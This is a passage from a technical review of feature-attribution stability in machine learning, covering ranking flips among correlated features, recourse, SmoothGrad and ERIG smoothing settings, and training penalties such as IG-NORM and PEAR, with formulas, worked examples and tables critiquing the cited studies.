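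Lean can't check whether real networks have the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that they do. Suppose swapping features j and k doesn't change the joint distribution of the features and the outcome. If a network gives j the higher score, swapping the weights that connect it to the two inputs produces a network that is just as accurate on average and gives k the higher score. If the starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every input, training is equally likely to produce either network.

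This argument never uses the correlation between j and k, so it also covers two independent features that matter equally. Caraker and colleagues are therefore wrong to list zero correlation as an escape. What correlation changes is how far apart the scores of such features can drift. In the best linear model of two standardized features, moving an amount d of weight from one feature to the other raises the mean squared error by

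$$2d^2(1 - \rho)$$

where ρ is their correlation. This is 2d² for unrelated features and 0.04d² for a correlation of 0.98, so training has fifty times less reason to correct the shift.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unreliable. In the breast cancer data, the mean area of the cell nuclei and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but boosted trees reversed their order only 2 percent of the time, because one clearly matters more than the other. The theorem requires only one model that disagrees about the order, so it can apply to a pair whose order almost never changes.

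Other results depend on axioms about how boosted trees choose features. They imply that the favored feature in a correlated group scores higher than the others by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

For ρ = 0.9, the formula gives a factor of 5.3. Caraker and colleagues estimated the factor by counting how often trees used each feature and found 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. They treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and have no equivalent for neural networks.

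The paper also defines the scores as global importance, averaged over many inputs. The impossibility proof works for the scores at one input too, provided that two models disagree there. But Caraker and colleagues also argue that individual explanations are on average at least as unstable as global ones, which doesn't follow. Suppose every model relies on x₁ for half of the patients and on x₂ for the other half. The two features are then almost tied globally, so small differences between models can reverse their global order, while each patient's ranking stays the same.

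### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how often rankings flip in practice, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each with different random seeds and computed global SHAP scores on a fixed set of rows. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 datasets (68 percent), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10 percent. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

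The survey counts a dataset as unstable even if the only pair of features that flips is near the bottom of the ranking, so it didn't measure how often the top feature changes. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the result as the "most important feature" changing in 68 percent of datasets. The survey also included no neural networks. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the test on eight datasets with three settings for the trees, between 50 and 75 percent of the datasets were unstable.

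The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 32 percent in some places and 60 percent in others. The appendix explains that 32 percent applies to pairs with a true flip rate of 10 percent, and 60 percent to pairs with a true flip rate of 15 percent.

But the small number of models can also produce false alarms. According to the same appendix, a pair with a true flip rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of being counted as unstable. With 30 such pairs, all independent, the chance of counting at least one would be 90 percent. Pairs in real data aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but it could contribute to the higher share among datasets with many features. The true share could therefore be above or below 68 percent.

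### Partial orders, intervals and groups

One alternative to a complete ranking is to keep only the comparisons on which all good models agree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, illustrate this with five neural networks trained on artificial data. Features x₁ and x₂ were correlated and played the same role in the true function, x₃ had a smaller effect, and x₄ had none. For the input being explained, the average SHAP scores were 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15, which ranks x₂ above x₁ without good reason. Four of the networks ranked x₁ and x₂ in the same order, but the fifth, which reversed them, had the second-lowest error. The partial order therefore leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered, but puts both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄.

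Laberge and colleagues prove that every comparison in their partial order also holds in the averaged rankings, so the partial order is at least as conservative. However, a single model that ranks two features in the opposite order can remove the comparison between them, and adding models can only remove comparisons, never restore them. Their method for covering all good models, not just a sample, works for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

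Intervals lead to similar answers. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) gives each feature a range of possible ranks and allows ties, so two features tied for first place both have ranks 1 to 2. The ranges reflect variation in a sample of importance scores, so if all the scores come from one network, the ranges can't show what retraining would change. Caraker and colleagues found this problem on artificial data, where repeating SHAP on resampled data for a single model left the flip rate at 16 to 19 percent, the same as without resampling.

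In tests, a rule that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals don't overlap lowered the flip rate to between 0.2 and 3.1 percent, depending on the correlation. But it ranked only about 55 percent of the pairs.

Comparing features by their separate score intervals can leave more pairs unordered than necessary. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) studies how SHAP scores change when the output values at the leaves of a tree are uncertain. Two features may reach the ends of their intervals under different leaf values, so the intervals can overlap even if one feature scores higher under every possible set of leaf values. Computing the difference between the two scores directly avoids this. If features 1 and 2 remain unordered but both always score above feature 3, someone who only needs the top two can still use the result.

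Another option is to score correlated features as a group. In the duplicated-column example, training always ends with weights that add up to 1, so the group's total gradient is 1 in every model. However, the total can change if one takes absolute values before adding. Some starting weights lead to the model 2x₁ − x₂, which makes the same predictions on the data, but the absolute values of its weights add up to 3. The report format that Caraker and colleagues recommend adds up averages of absolute SHAP scores, so the group total that they describe as stable can vary between equivalent models. Group scores, like the cells of a Grad-CAM map, also do not show which member of the group the model uses.

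Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing feature with values plausible given the features still present. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility also applies to these scores if two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. Their proof starts from a model in which the two features have unequal conditional scores. No such model exists for perfect duplicates, which always split the credit equally, as in the previous section. Their scores are stable, but only because the two features tie in every model.

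When the effects differ, conditional scores may be able to order the features. How large the difference has to be is unclear, because two experiments in the paper give conflicting results. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that average 1, one table shows a flip rate of 40 percent when the effects differ by 0.5, and another shows no flips once they differ by 0.2. The second experiment used a mode of the SHAP software that fills in missing features without regard to the others, so it doesn't test conditional Shapley values.

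### Attributions that tell people what to change

An older impossibility theorem concerns input stability. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider people who want to change a model's decision about them, such as a rejected loan application. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, for every input where moving at most a distance δ can achieve the desired change, it points in a direction where such a move succeeds. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input. Fokkema et al. prove that, under mild conditions on what people want, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

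Their one-dimensional example is f(x) = x². Suppose that a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change x by at most 1. Moving right by 1 raises the output by

$$(x + 1)^2 - x^2 = 2x + 1$$

which is at least 0.5 if x ≥ −0.25. By symmetry, moving left works if x ≤ 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But zero gives no direction, and at every point in between the person could succeed by moving.

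SmoothGrad gives a score of 2x here, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0, so it gives no direction there even though either would work. An attribution of −1 for negative x and +1 otherwise always gives usable advice, but it jumps at x = 0, so two nearly identical people on either side of that point would get opposite instructions. Fokkema and colleagues argue that for recourse, usable advice should take priority over robustness.

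A more realistic constructed example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, even though darkening the background would have fixed the problem.

In these examples, input stability conflicts with recourse, not with faithfulness. The gradient 2x describes x² correctly and is continuous. The theorem also holds for one fixed model, whereas the ranking theorem requires at least two models that disagree. Neither implies the other. For example, a linear model has the same gradient at every input, but retraining can still reverse the order of its features.

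Some models allow both recourse and robustness when the goal is to get into an accepted class. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, which has no dents or holes, then every input has exactly one nearest accepted point, and the direction to that point changes continuously as the input changes. If the accepted region is everything outside a circle, the center has no single nearest accepted point, because all directions are equally good there.

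Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. For x², the set would be "left" below −0.25, "left or right" between −0.25 and 0.25, and "right" above 0.25. The set still changes at each border, but one direction stays valid on both sides, so two people with nearly the same x always share at least one direction.

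## How much smoothing can an explanation take before it stops telling features apart?

Some attribution methods have a setting that makes the scores steadier. If it is set too high, every feature gets nearly the same score, or every class gets nearly the same map. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure both effects at once.

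### A score for stability and sensitivity

The analysis starts with the attributions for every output of the network at one input, for example all 1,000 classes of an image classifier. The redistribution matrix R has one row per feature and one column per output. Column j is the attribution for output j divided by its total, so it sums to 1. The explanation of a list of outputs y is the product Ry. For a single class, y contains that class's logit and zeros elsewhere.

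The singular values of a matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest one limits how long an explanation can be compared with the outputs it explains:

$$\|Ry\|_2 \le \sigma_1 \|y\|_2$$

Maess and colleagues define stability as 1/σ₁. They define sensitivity, the ability to give different outputs different explanations, as the norm of all the singular values. Their overall score is the product:

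$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1} \cdot \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Three small matrices, written row by row, show how it works:

| Matrix | σ₁ and σ₂ | Stability | Sensitivity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity [1, 0; 0, 1] | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Uniform [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy [3, −2; −2, 3] | 5 and 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The identity matrix credits each output to its own feature. The uniform matrix gives both outputs the same explanation. The noisy matrix has large positive and negative scores that mostly cancel. If the outputs change from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), the identity matrix's explanation changes by the same amounts, but the noisy matrix's explanation goes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). The noisy matrix also has the highest sensitivity, so ranking by sensitivity alone would favor noise. Its product, however, is close to the uniform matrix's and nearly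 1, the lowest possible value.

This stability measures how strongly a method amplifies the outputs it explains. Maess and colleagues treat strong amplification as a sign of noise. The measure differs from input stability because its calculation never compares two inputs.

The product also can't detect wrong explanations. The matrix [0, 1; 1, 0] credits each output to the wrong feature, but it gets the same scores as the identity because swapping rows doesn't change the singular values. A method that ignored the network and always assigned each class its own arbitrary pixel would get a perfect score, like the constant attribution in the section on measurement.

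### The γ setting in relevance propagation

The γ rule for relevance propagation gives extra weight to positive contributions. If unit j has activation aⱼ and its connection to unit k has weight wⱼₖ, its share of unit k's relevance is

$$R_{j|k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^+)}$$

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule from the first section.

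Suppose a ReLU unit receives contributions of 10 and −9, so its output is 1. With γ = 0, the two inputs get relevance shares of 10 and −9, which sum to 1 but have absolute values that sum to 19. With γ = 0.3, the shares are 3.25 and −2.25, and the absolute sum falls to 5.5. As γ grows further, the shares approach 1 and 0, so the explanation gradually loses the evidence against the output.

For a whole layer, let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive input among the active units. Maess and colleagues prove that the layer multiplies the absolute sum of the relevance by at most

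$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

With c = 0.9, as in the example, the bound is 19 for γ = 0, 13.9 for γ = 0.04 and 5.5 for γ = 0.3. The bounds for successive layers multiply, so for ten such layers, raising γ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the combined bound by a factor of about 240,000. The actual change may be much smaller, because only the worst unit in each layer reaches the bound.

Maess and colleagues tested the rule on 100 images each from ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Raising γ increased stability and reduced sensitivity on both. The best γ depended on the measure:

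| Measure | Best γ, ImageNet | Best γ, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Stability times sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.10 |

Maess and colleagues report that the ImageNet maps may no longer distinguish between classes at γ = 0.3, yet that value scores best on both pixel flipping and entropy. Pixel flipping probably favors it because the metric tracks only the class being explained, so a map can score well even if it would look the same for every other class. The lower γ is better for learning why the network chose "cockatoo" over another bird, but the higher one may be better for learning only which pixels the cockatoo score depends on.

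Relevance propagation reached the best products, 1.24 on ImageNet and 1.18 on MNIST, but these are low compared with the maximum, which is the square root of the number of classes (about 31.6 and 3.16). So one pattern dominates the explanations of all the classes. Some overlap is expected because the classes compete over the same object in the image, but raising γ increases it. When Maess and colleagues split the map for one image into the contributions of individual singular values, raising γ from 0.04 to 0.11 shifted more of the map to the first few singular values.

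### SmoothGrad's noise level

SmoothGrad's setting is the standard deviation σ of its noise. The averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed version of the function, in which sharp corners are rounded. The function min(x₁, x₂) shows what this does. With equal noise on both inputs, the smoothed score of x₁ is the probability that x₁ is still the smaller one after adding the noise:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

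where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and x₂ gets the rest.

| Noise σ | Scores at (1, 1.01) | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.76, 0.24) |
| 10 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.56, 0.44) |

Noise of 0.1 removes nearly all of the jump between the first two inputs and still leaves the features distinguishable at (1, 3), where x₁ is clearly smaller. Noise of 10 makes the features look almost equally important everywhere. This is correct if the inputs can change by 10, because x₂ does matter then, but most users have much smaller changes in mind.

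For other functions, more noise may not improve stability. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) varied SmoothGrad's noise for several simple functions of three variables. They measured faithfulness by the distance from the original gradient, and robustness by the distances between the explanations of different inputs. More noise reduced faithfulness without changing robustness for a sum of cubes, and worsened both for a sum of exponentials.

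Exact formulas for the average gradient under noise explain these results:

| Function of each input | Gradient | Average gradient with noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3σ² |
| eˣ | eˣ | e^(σ²/2) · eˣ |
| sin x | cos x | e^(−σ²/2) · cos x |

For cubes, the noise adds the same constant to every score at every input, so the differences between explanations stay the same, but the features become harder to tell apart. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the scores are 3 and 12 without noise and 15 and 24 with σ = 2, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.6. For exponentials, the noise multiplies every score by the same factor, which increases all the distances without changing any ranking. Only the sine function's scores vary less as the noise increases, as users of SmoothGrad would expect.

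In Maess and colleagues' tests on real networks, more noise raised stability and lowered sensitivity, as expected. But the best noise level again depended on the measure. On ImageNet, it was 0.32 by the product, 0.1 by pixel flipping and 0.03 by entropy. Entropy failed at the task researchers usually use it for, because barely smoothed maps did well on it despite being clearly noisy. In such maps, a few extremely noisy pixels account for much of the total attribution score, so the rest of the noise hardly affects the entropy.

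On MNIST, the product for SmoothGrad stayed at about 1.00, the minimum, at every noise level. This may be an artifact of dividing each column of the matrix by its total. Gradients can be positive or negative, so a column may sum to almost zero, and dividing by that sum gives the column huge values that dominate the others. Because these results disagree, SmoothGrad's gains on genetic data don't show which noise level is right for another network.

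### Medians and noisier paths

A mean over noisy copies is sensitive to outliers. If four copies give a pixel a score of 0.1 and a fifth gives it 1, the mean is 0.28 but the median is 0.1. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate the median. They compute a confidence interval for it and average the scores inside that interval. The interval needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, because a continuous score has a 50 percent chance of exceeding its median. If the median were at or below some threshold, the chance of ten copies all scoring above that threshold would be at most 1 in 1,024.

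Their method can label features as significantly important, significantly unimportant or undecided. In their tests on images, it was more stable than SmoothGrad and only slightly changed faithfulness at the original input.

However, the median can lower recall. Gan and colleagues mention a pixel that LIME scores 0 in 60 percent of the noisy copies and 1 in the rest. Its median is 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant, although its mean of 0.4 would show that it often matters.

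*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) builds the noise into a path method called Reveal-IG. Its path runs through a series of noise distributions instead of single points. For images, the path starts with wide noise around an average image and ends with narrow noise around the actual one. Reveal-IG divides the change in the network's average output along this path among the input features, so the scores sum to that change.

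The width of the final noise determines how fine a detail the explanation can show. One version of Reveal-IG sets the width for each image to the largest value at which the average logit keeps at least 95 percent of its original value. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on how much noise the network can take before its logit drops. Features may still blur together, because the logit could stay above that threshold under noise that obscures which pixels produced it.

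Murphy and Shrestha measured the stability of Reveal-IG on three tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. The table shows the results for predicting demand for shared bikes. Max-sensitivity is lower for more stable methods. For the direction test, they added features once from highest score to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and compared the predictions. A larger difference means the signs and order of the scores better match the features' effects.

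| Method | Max-sensitivity | Direction test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.01 | 0.08 |
| Reveal-IG | 2.47 | 0.97 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.12 | 1.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.44 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 13.06 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient | 30.12 | 0.10 |

SmoothGrad was more than twice as stable as plain gradients but barely better on the direction test. That test puts both methods at a disadvantage because they return slopes, not contributions. Comparing Reveal-IG with Integrated Gradients is fairer, and there smoothing improved both stability and direction-test results. On the other two datasets, which involve predicting house prices and wine quality, Reveal-IG was the most stable method. Kernel SHAP did best on the direction test on all three datasets.

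The improvement takes much more computing time. Explaining one image took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients, and explaining one row of the bike data took about a thousand times as long as with the other methods.

### A temperature for Integrated Gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (ERIG) adds a setting to path attribution without adding noise. At each step along the path, the output changes by some amount, and ERIG divides this change among the features. If gᵢ is the derivative for feature i, that feature's share is

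$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

Raising the temperature τ makes the shares more even. For gradients of 2 and 1, the first feature gets almost everything at τ = 0.3, while the shares are about (0.73, 0.27) at τ = 3 and (0.52, 0.48) at τ = 30. The formula gives the most even (maximum-entropy) shares that keep the weighted average of the squared gradients above a chosen level.

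The paper splits the change in an attribution caused by a small change in the input into two parts. One comes from the change in the network's output, and its bound doesn't depend on τ. The other comes from the change in the shares, and its bound is proportional to 1/(2τ). The theorem can't be used to find the best τ, because the constants in the bounds are usually impossible to compute for a deep network. In tests of values from 0.001 to 1,000, faithfulness and localization peaked near τ = 3, and raising τ further added little stability.

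The effect of τ = 3 depends on the units of the network's inputs and output. Multiplying the output by 10 makes the squared gradients 100 times larger, so τ = 3 then gives the same shares that τ = 0.03 gave before. A user who explains logits instead of probabilities, or rescales the pixels, would have to search for τ again.

ERIG with τ = 3 was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method across eleven networks on ImageNet and a set of pet photographs. Localization, the overlap of the attribution with the object's outline, improved by about 24 percent. Faithfulness hardly changed, with ERIG 0.44 percent ahead on ImageNet and 0.40 percent behind on the pet photographs.

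### Are ERIG's scores only flatter?

More even shares lower the usual stability measures even if the ranking remains just as unstable. Suppose the output rises by 1 in a single step, and a small change to the input swaps the gradients from (2, 1) to (1, 2):

| τ | Scores before | Scores after | Distance | Distance divided by length of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
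| 30 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The ranking reverses in both rows, but both measures are more than eight times better at τ = 30. The last column corresponds to relative input stability as the ERIG paper computes it. This measure corrects for scores that are small overall, but not for scores that are nearly equal.

This could also explain why faithfulness hardly changed. At any single step, a larger squared gradient gets a larger share whatever the temperature. The paper's faithfulness tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect that the differences have shrunk.

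The published results suggest that flattening accounts for part of ERIG's gain in stability. On ImageNet, ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of 31 to 200 on max-sensitivity, but by a factor of only 1.4 to 13 on relative input stability. On one of the five networks for pet photographs, it had the worst relative input stability of all six methods.

It is more informative to compare ERIG with IDGI, an earlier method whose shares are proportional to the squared gradients. Both methods divide the same total change in output, and among score vectors with the same total, the one with equal scores is the shortest. Dividing max-sensitivity by relative input stability gives a rough estimate of relative length. By this estimate, ERIG's score vectors are about six to twelve times shorter than IDGI's on ImageNet, so their scores are closer to equal.

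The entropy and localization results show that the remaining differences between pixels in ERIG's maps form a clear pattern, with a low-scoring background and most of the score on the object, but they don't show that the original scores were far apart. The appendix reports that ERIG's maps had the lowest entropy on all six ImageNet networks, meaning that the scores were concentrated on few pixels. However, it calculates entropy after converting the maps to 256 shades of gray, which stretches small differences until they fill the whole range. The localization test also rescales the maps first.

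Readers can therefore still tell features apart in ERIG's maps at τ = 3, at least after rescaling, but the factor of 47 overstates how much more stable the feature rankings are. Rank correlation or top-k overlap between the maps of nearby inputs would measure this stability directly, but the paper reports neither.

The paper also tests a variant that multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient, so a feature's contributions cancel out when its gradient keeps changing sign. On ImageNet, this raised the overlap with the object's outline from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25. But the variant was less faithful and less stable on every network. The cancellation removed pixels outside the object that the network responded to, so better localization again meant losing relevant features.

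### Setting the balance directly

All of these settings control the balance between properties indirectly. Tadesse and colleagues instead write the desired properties into an objective and search for the scores that minimize it. For inputs x₁ to x_N with score lists w₁ to w_N, one version is

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} \|w_n - w_m\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_C \sum_n \|w_n\|_1$$

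The first term penalizes departures from the gradient, the second penalizes differences between the explanations of different inputs, and the third penalizes complexity, measured as the total absolute score. The user chooses the weight of each term.

This version treats all pairs of inputs as equally similar, as in most of their experiments on simple functions. Without the complexity term, the solution is then a blend of each input's own gradient and the average gradient ḡ:

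$$w_n = (1 - t)\,\nabla f(x_n) + t\,\bar{g}, \qquad t = \frac{2N\lambda_R}{\lambda_F + 2N\lambda_R}$$

Suppose two inputs have gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3). With t = 0.5, the explanations are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). With t = 1, both explanations are (2, 2), so they are perfectly robust but no longer distinguish the features. This method improves on the partly constant attribution from the section on measurement because the constant part describes the model's average behavior and the user knows how large it is. If only nearby inputs count as similar, the method averages over neighbors instead, much as SmoothGrad does.

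The complexity term reduces richness more directly. Without the robustness term, it moves every score toward zero by λ_C/(2λ_F) and sets any score smaller than that in magnitude to zero. With a reduction of 0.5, the gradient (3, 1, 0.2) becomes (2.5, 0.5, 0), so the third feature drops out of the explanation. This happens even for a linear model, where faithfulness and robustness don't conflict.

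In Tadesse and colleagues' tests, this approach was the only one that covered the full range of trade-offs for most functions. SmoothGrad and LIME often gave explanations that were worse than necessary on both properties. This result is partly built in, because the tests scored each method on the quantities that this approach minimizes. Because faithfulness is measured by closeness to the gradient, the method can also give a score of zero to the only input of a saturated function without penalty. It becomes slow for large problems, and it can include complexity only if all the inputs to be explained are known in advance.

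Tadesse and colleagues want users to set the weights according to their task. They cite user studies in which people who audited models did better with faithful explanations, however complex, while people who reasoned about hypothetical cases did better with robust ones. Their advice is less clear for detecting bias. In a table, they rank smoothness, meaning similar scores for similar features such as neighboring pixels, above faithfulness for this task, but they later call a more faithful and less compact explanation essential for it.

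Whoever relies on the explanation should set the weights before seeing the results. In a laboratory, that means the biologists who will test the genes. In an audit, it means the auditor rather than the company under review. A lender who could choose the complexity weight could raise it until an embarrassing feature with a small score dropped to zero, and could still truthfully say that the explanation was optimal for the chosen weights. A developer can supply default weights, but readers need to see the weights along with the scores, because a zero could mean either that the model ignores a feature or that the penalty removed it.

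## Does training a network for stable explanations cost it features?

A developer who can retrain a network doesn't have to smooth its explanations afterward. Stability regularization changes the network itself by adding a penalty to the loss that training minimizes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \, \Omega(\theta, x) \big]$$

θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the usual loss for wrong predictions, Ω measures how easily the attributions change, and λ sets the weight of Ω relative to ℓ. If λ is very large, the network can minimize the total loss by giving the same output for every input. Its gradients are then zero everywhere and never change, but it no longer uses any features. The question is how many features a network loses at values of λ that people would use in practice.

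### Penalizing changes in the attribution

The first penalties of this kind were a defense against attacks like those of Ghorbani and colleagues. *FAR* (2020) gives the general form, which is the worst change in the attribution within a distance ε of the input:

$$\Omega = \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon} d\big(\phi(\tilde{x}), \phi(x)\big)$$

The best-known version, IG-NORM, comes from *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019). It applies Integrated Gradients to the loss at an altered input x̃, with x as the baseline, and penalizes the sum of the absolute scores. Each training step first searches for the x̃ with the largest penalty and then updates the weights. The update requires second derivatives, which makes training slow.

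The scores add up to the change in the loss between x and x̃, a property called completeness. The sum of their absolute values is at least as large as this change, so penalizing that sum also limits how much a small change to the input can raise the loss. Adversarial training has the same aim, and *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) describes attributional robustness as an extension of the adversarial training objective. If a change to the input raises the loss by 3 through one feature and lowers it by 2 through another, adversarial training penalizes only the net rise of 1, while IG-NORM penalizes the total of 5. The network can reduce the IG-NORM penalty by responding less to every feature, including the relevant ones.

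Later work, such as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), compared the directions of the two attributions instead. Direction doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so shrinking all the network's gradients doesn't by itself lower the penalty.

Low curvature keeps gradients stable, so one can also penalize curvature, but some so-called curvature penalties measure something else. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) tests an "explicit curvature" penalty that is actually the squared length of the gradient. For example, the function 3x₁ + x₂ has no curvature, so a true curvature penalty would be 0, but the squared length of its gradient is 10. A network computing this function can lower that penalty by relying less on both features.

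Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet50 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Their sensitivity measure is based on how far a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can rotate the gradient. Lower values mean more stable gradients.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
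| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, with softplus replacing ReLU afterward | 10% | 0.00 |

The last network has perfectly stable gradients, but it is no more accurate than random guessing. The gradient penalty and the large learning rate seem to improve both accuracy and stability. But the ordinary network was a weak baseline. Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3 percent on the same ten classes with ordinary training and a smaller network. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from better training in general, so the comparison doesn't show that stability doesn't reduce accuracy.

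The large learning rate adds no computing time, whereas the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. Large steps keep training from settling on weights where small changes greatly affect the loss. Because the first layer multiplies the input by the weights, changing the input has the same effect as some change to those weights, so the network also becomes less sensitive to its input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this argument under idealized assumptions. The benefit often didn't extend to maps based on a transformer's attention weights.

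### Training two explainers to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, penalize disagreement between two attribution methods rather than between two inputs. Their method, PEAR, uses plain gradients φ₁ and Integrated Gradients φ₂:

$$(1 - \lambda)\, \ell \;-\; \lambda \big[ \mu\, s(\phi_1, \phi_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(\phi_1, \phi_2) \big]$$

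Here s is the rank correlation, p is the ordinary correlation of the scores, and μ balances the two. The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, presumably by mistake, since that would reward disagreement. Ranks have no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth approximation.

The tests of PEAR used three tabular datasets with six or seven columns each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order by the two explanation methods in the training penalty rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also improved between methods outside the penalty, from 56 to 79 percent for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

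To check that the explanations were still informative, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers. On the electricity data, LIME placed a random column among the top five in 11.8 percent of cases with ordinary training and 9.1 percent with PEAR. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent.

This test measures precision, not recall. A network that used only one feature would pass it and also achieve perfect agreement, because both methods would give that feature the whole score. The small loss of accuracy suggests that PEAR didn't remove much unique information, but the network could have dropped features that duplicate others.

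PEAR also made the networks closer to linear. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, did too, but it hardly improved agreement. One possible reason is that the two explanation methods can disagree even about a linear model, where the gradient for feature i is wᵢ and its Integrated Gradients score is wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′).

### Priors on the form of an attribution

An attribution prior penalizes attributions that differ from what is expected. The simplest kind compares them with scores people set by hand, such as zero for every background pixel. Such a prior is meant to remove features, and if it works, the network stops using the background.

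Researchers in genomics have used a Fourier prior, which treats the attribution scores along a DNA sequence as a signal and penalizes its high frequencies, meaning rapid variation from one position to the next. The idea is that proteins bind to short stretches of DNA, so the relevant positions should be next to one another. But a high score at a single position contains all frequencies equally, so the prior penalizes it more than the same total score spread over a stretch. If a single DNA letter is decisive, the network will learn to use it only if the data outweigh this penalty.

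### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Adversarial training contains no term for attributions. It makes the network classify the worst altered version of each training image correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \Big]$$

Under this limit, no pixel may change by more than ε. A network whose output hardly changes under such changes to the image can't have steep gradients near the training images, and this often makes its gradient maps more stable too.

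As described in the section on measurement, adversarial training made gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST more concentrated but worsened their relative output stability. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues tried to fix the loss of stability by adding a smoothing block after the first block of layers. It blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. The table shows the results for gradient maps. The faithfulness score is higher when removing the highest-scoring pixels hurts the network more.

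| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
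| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
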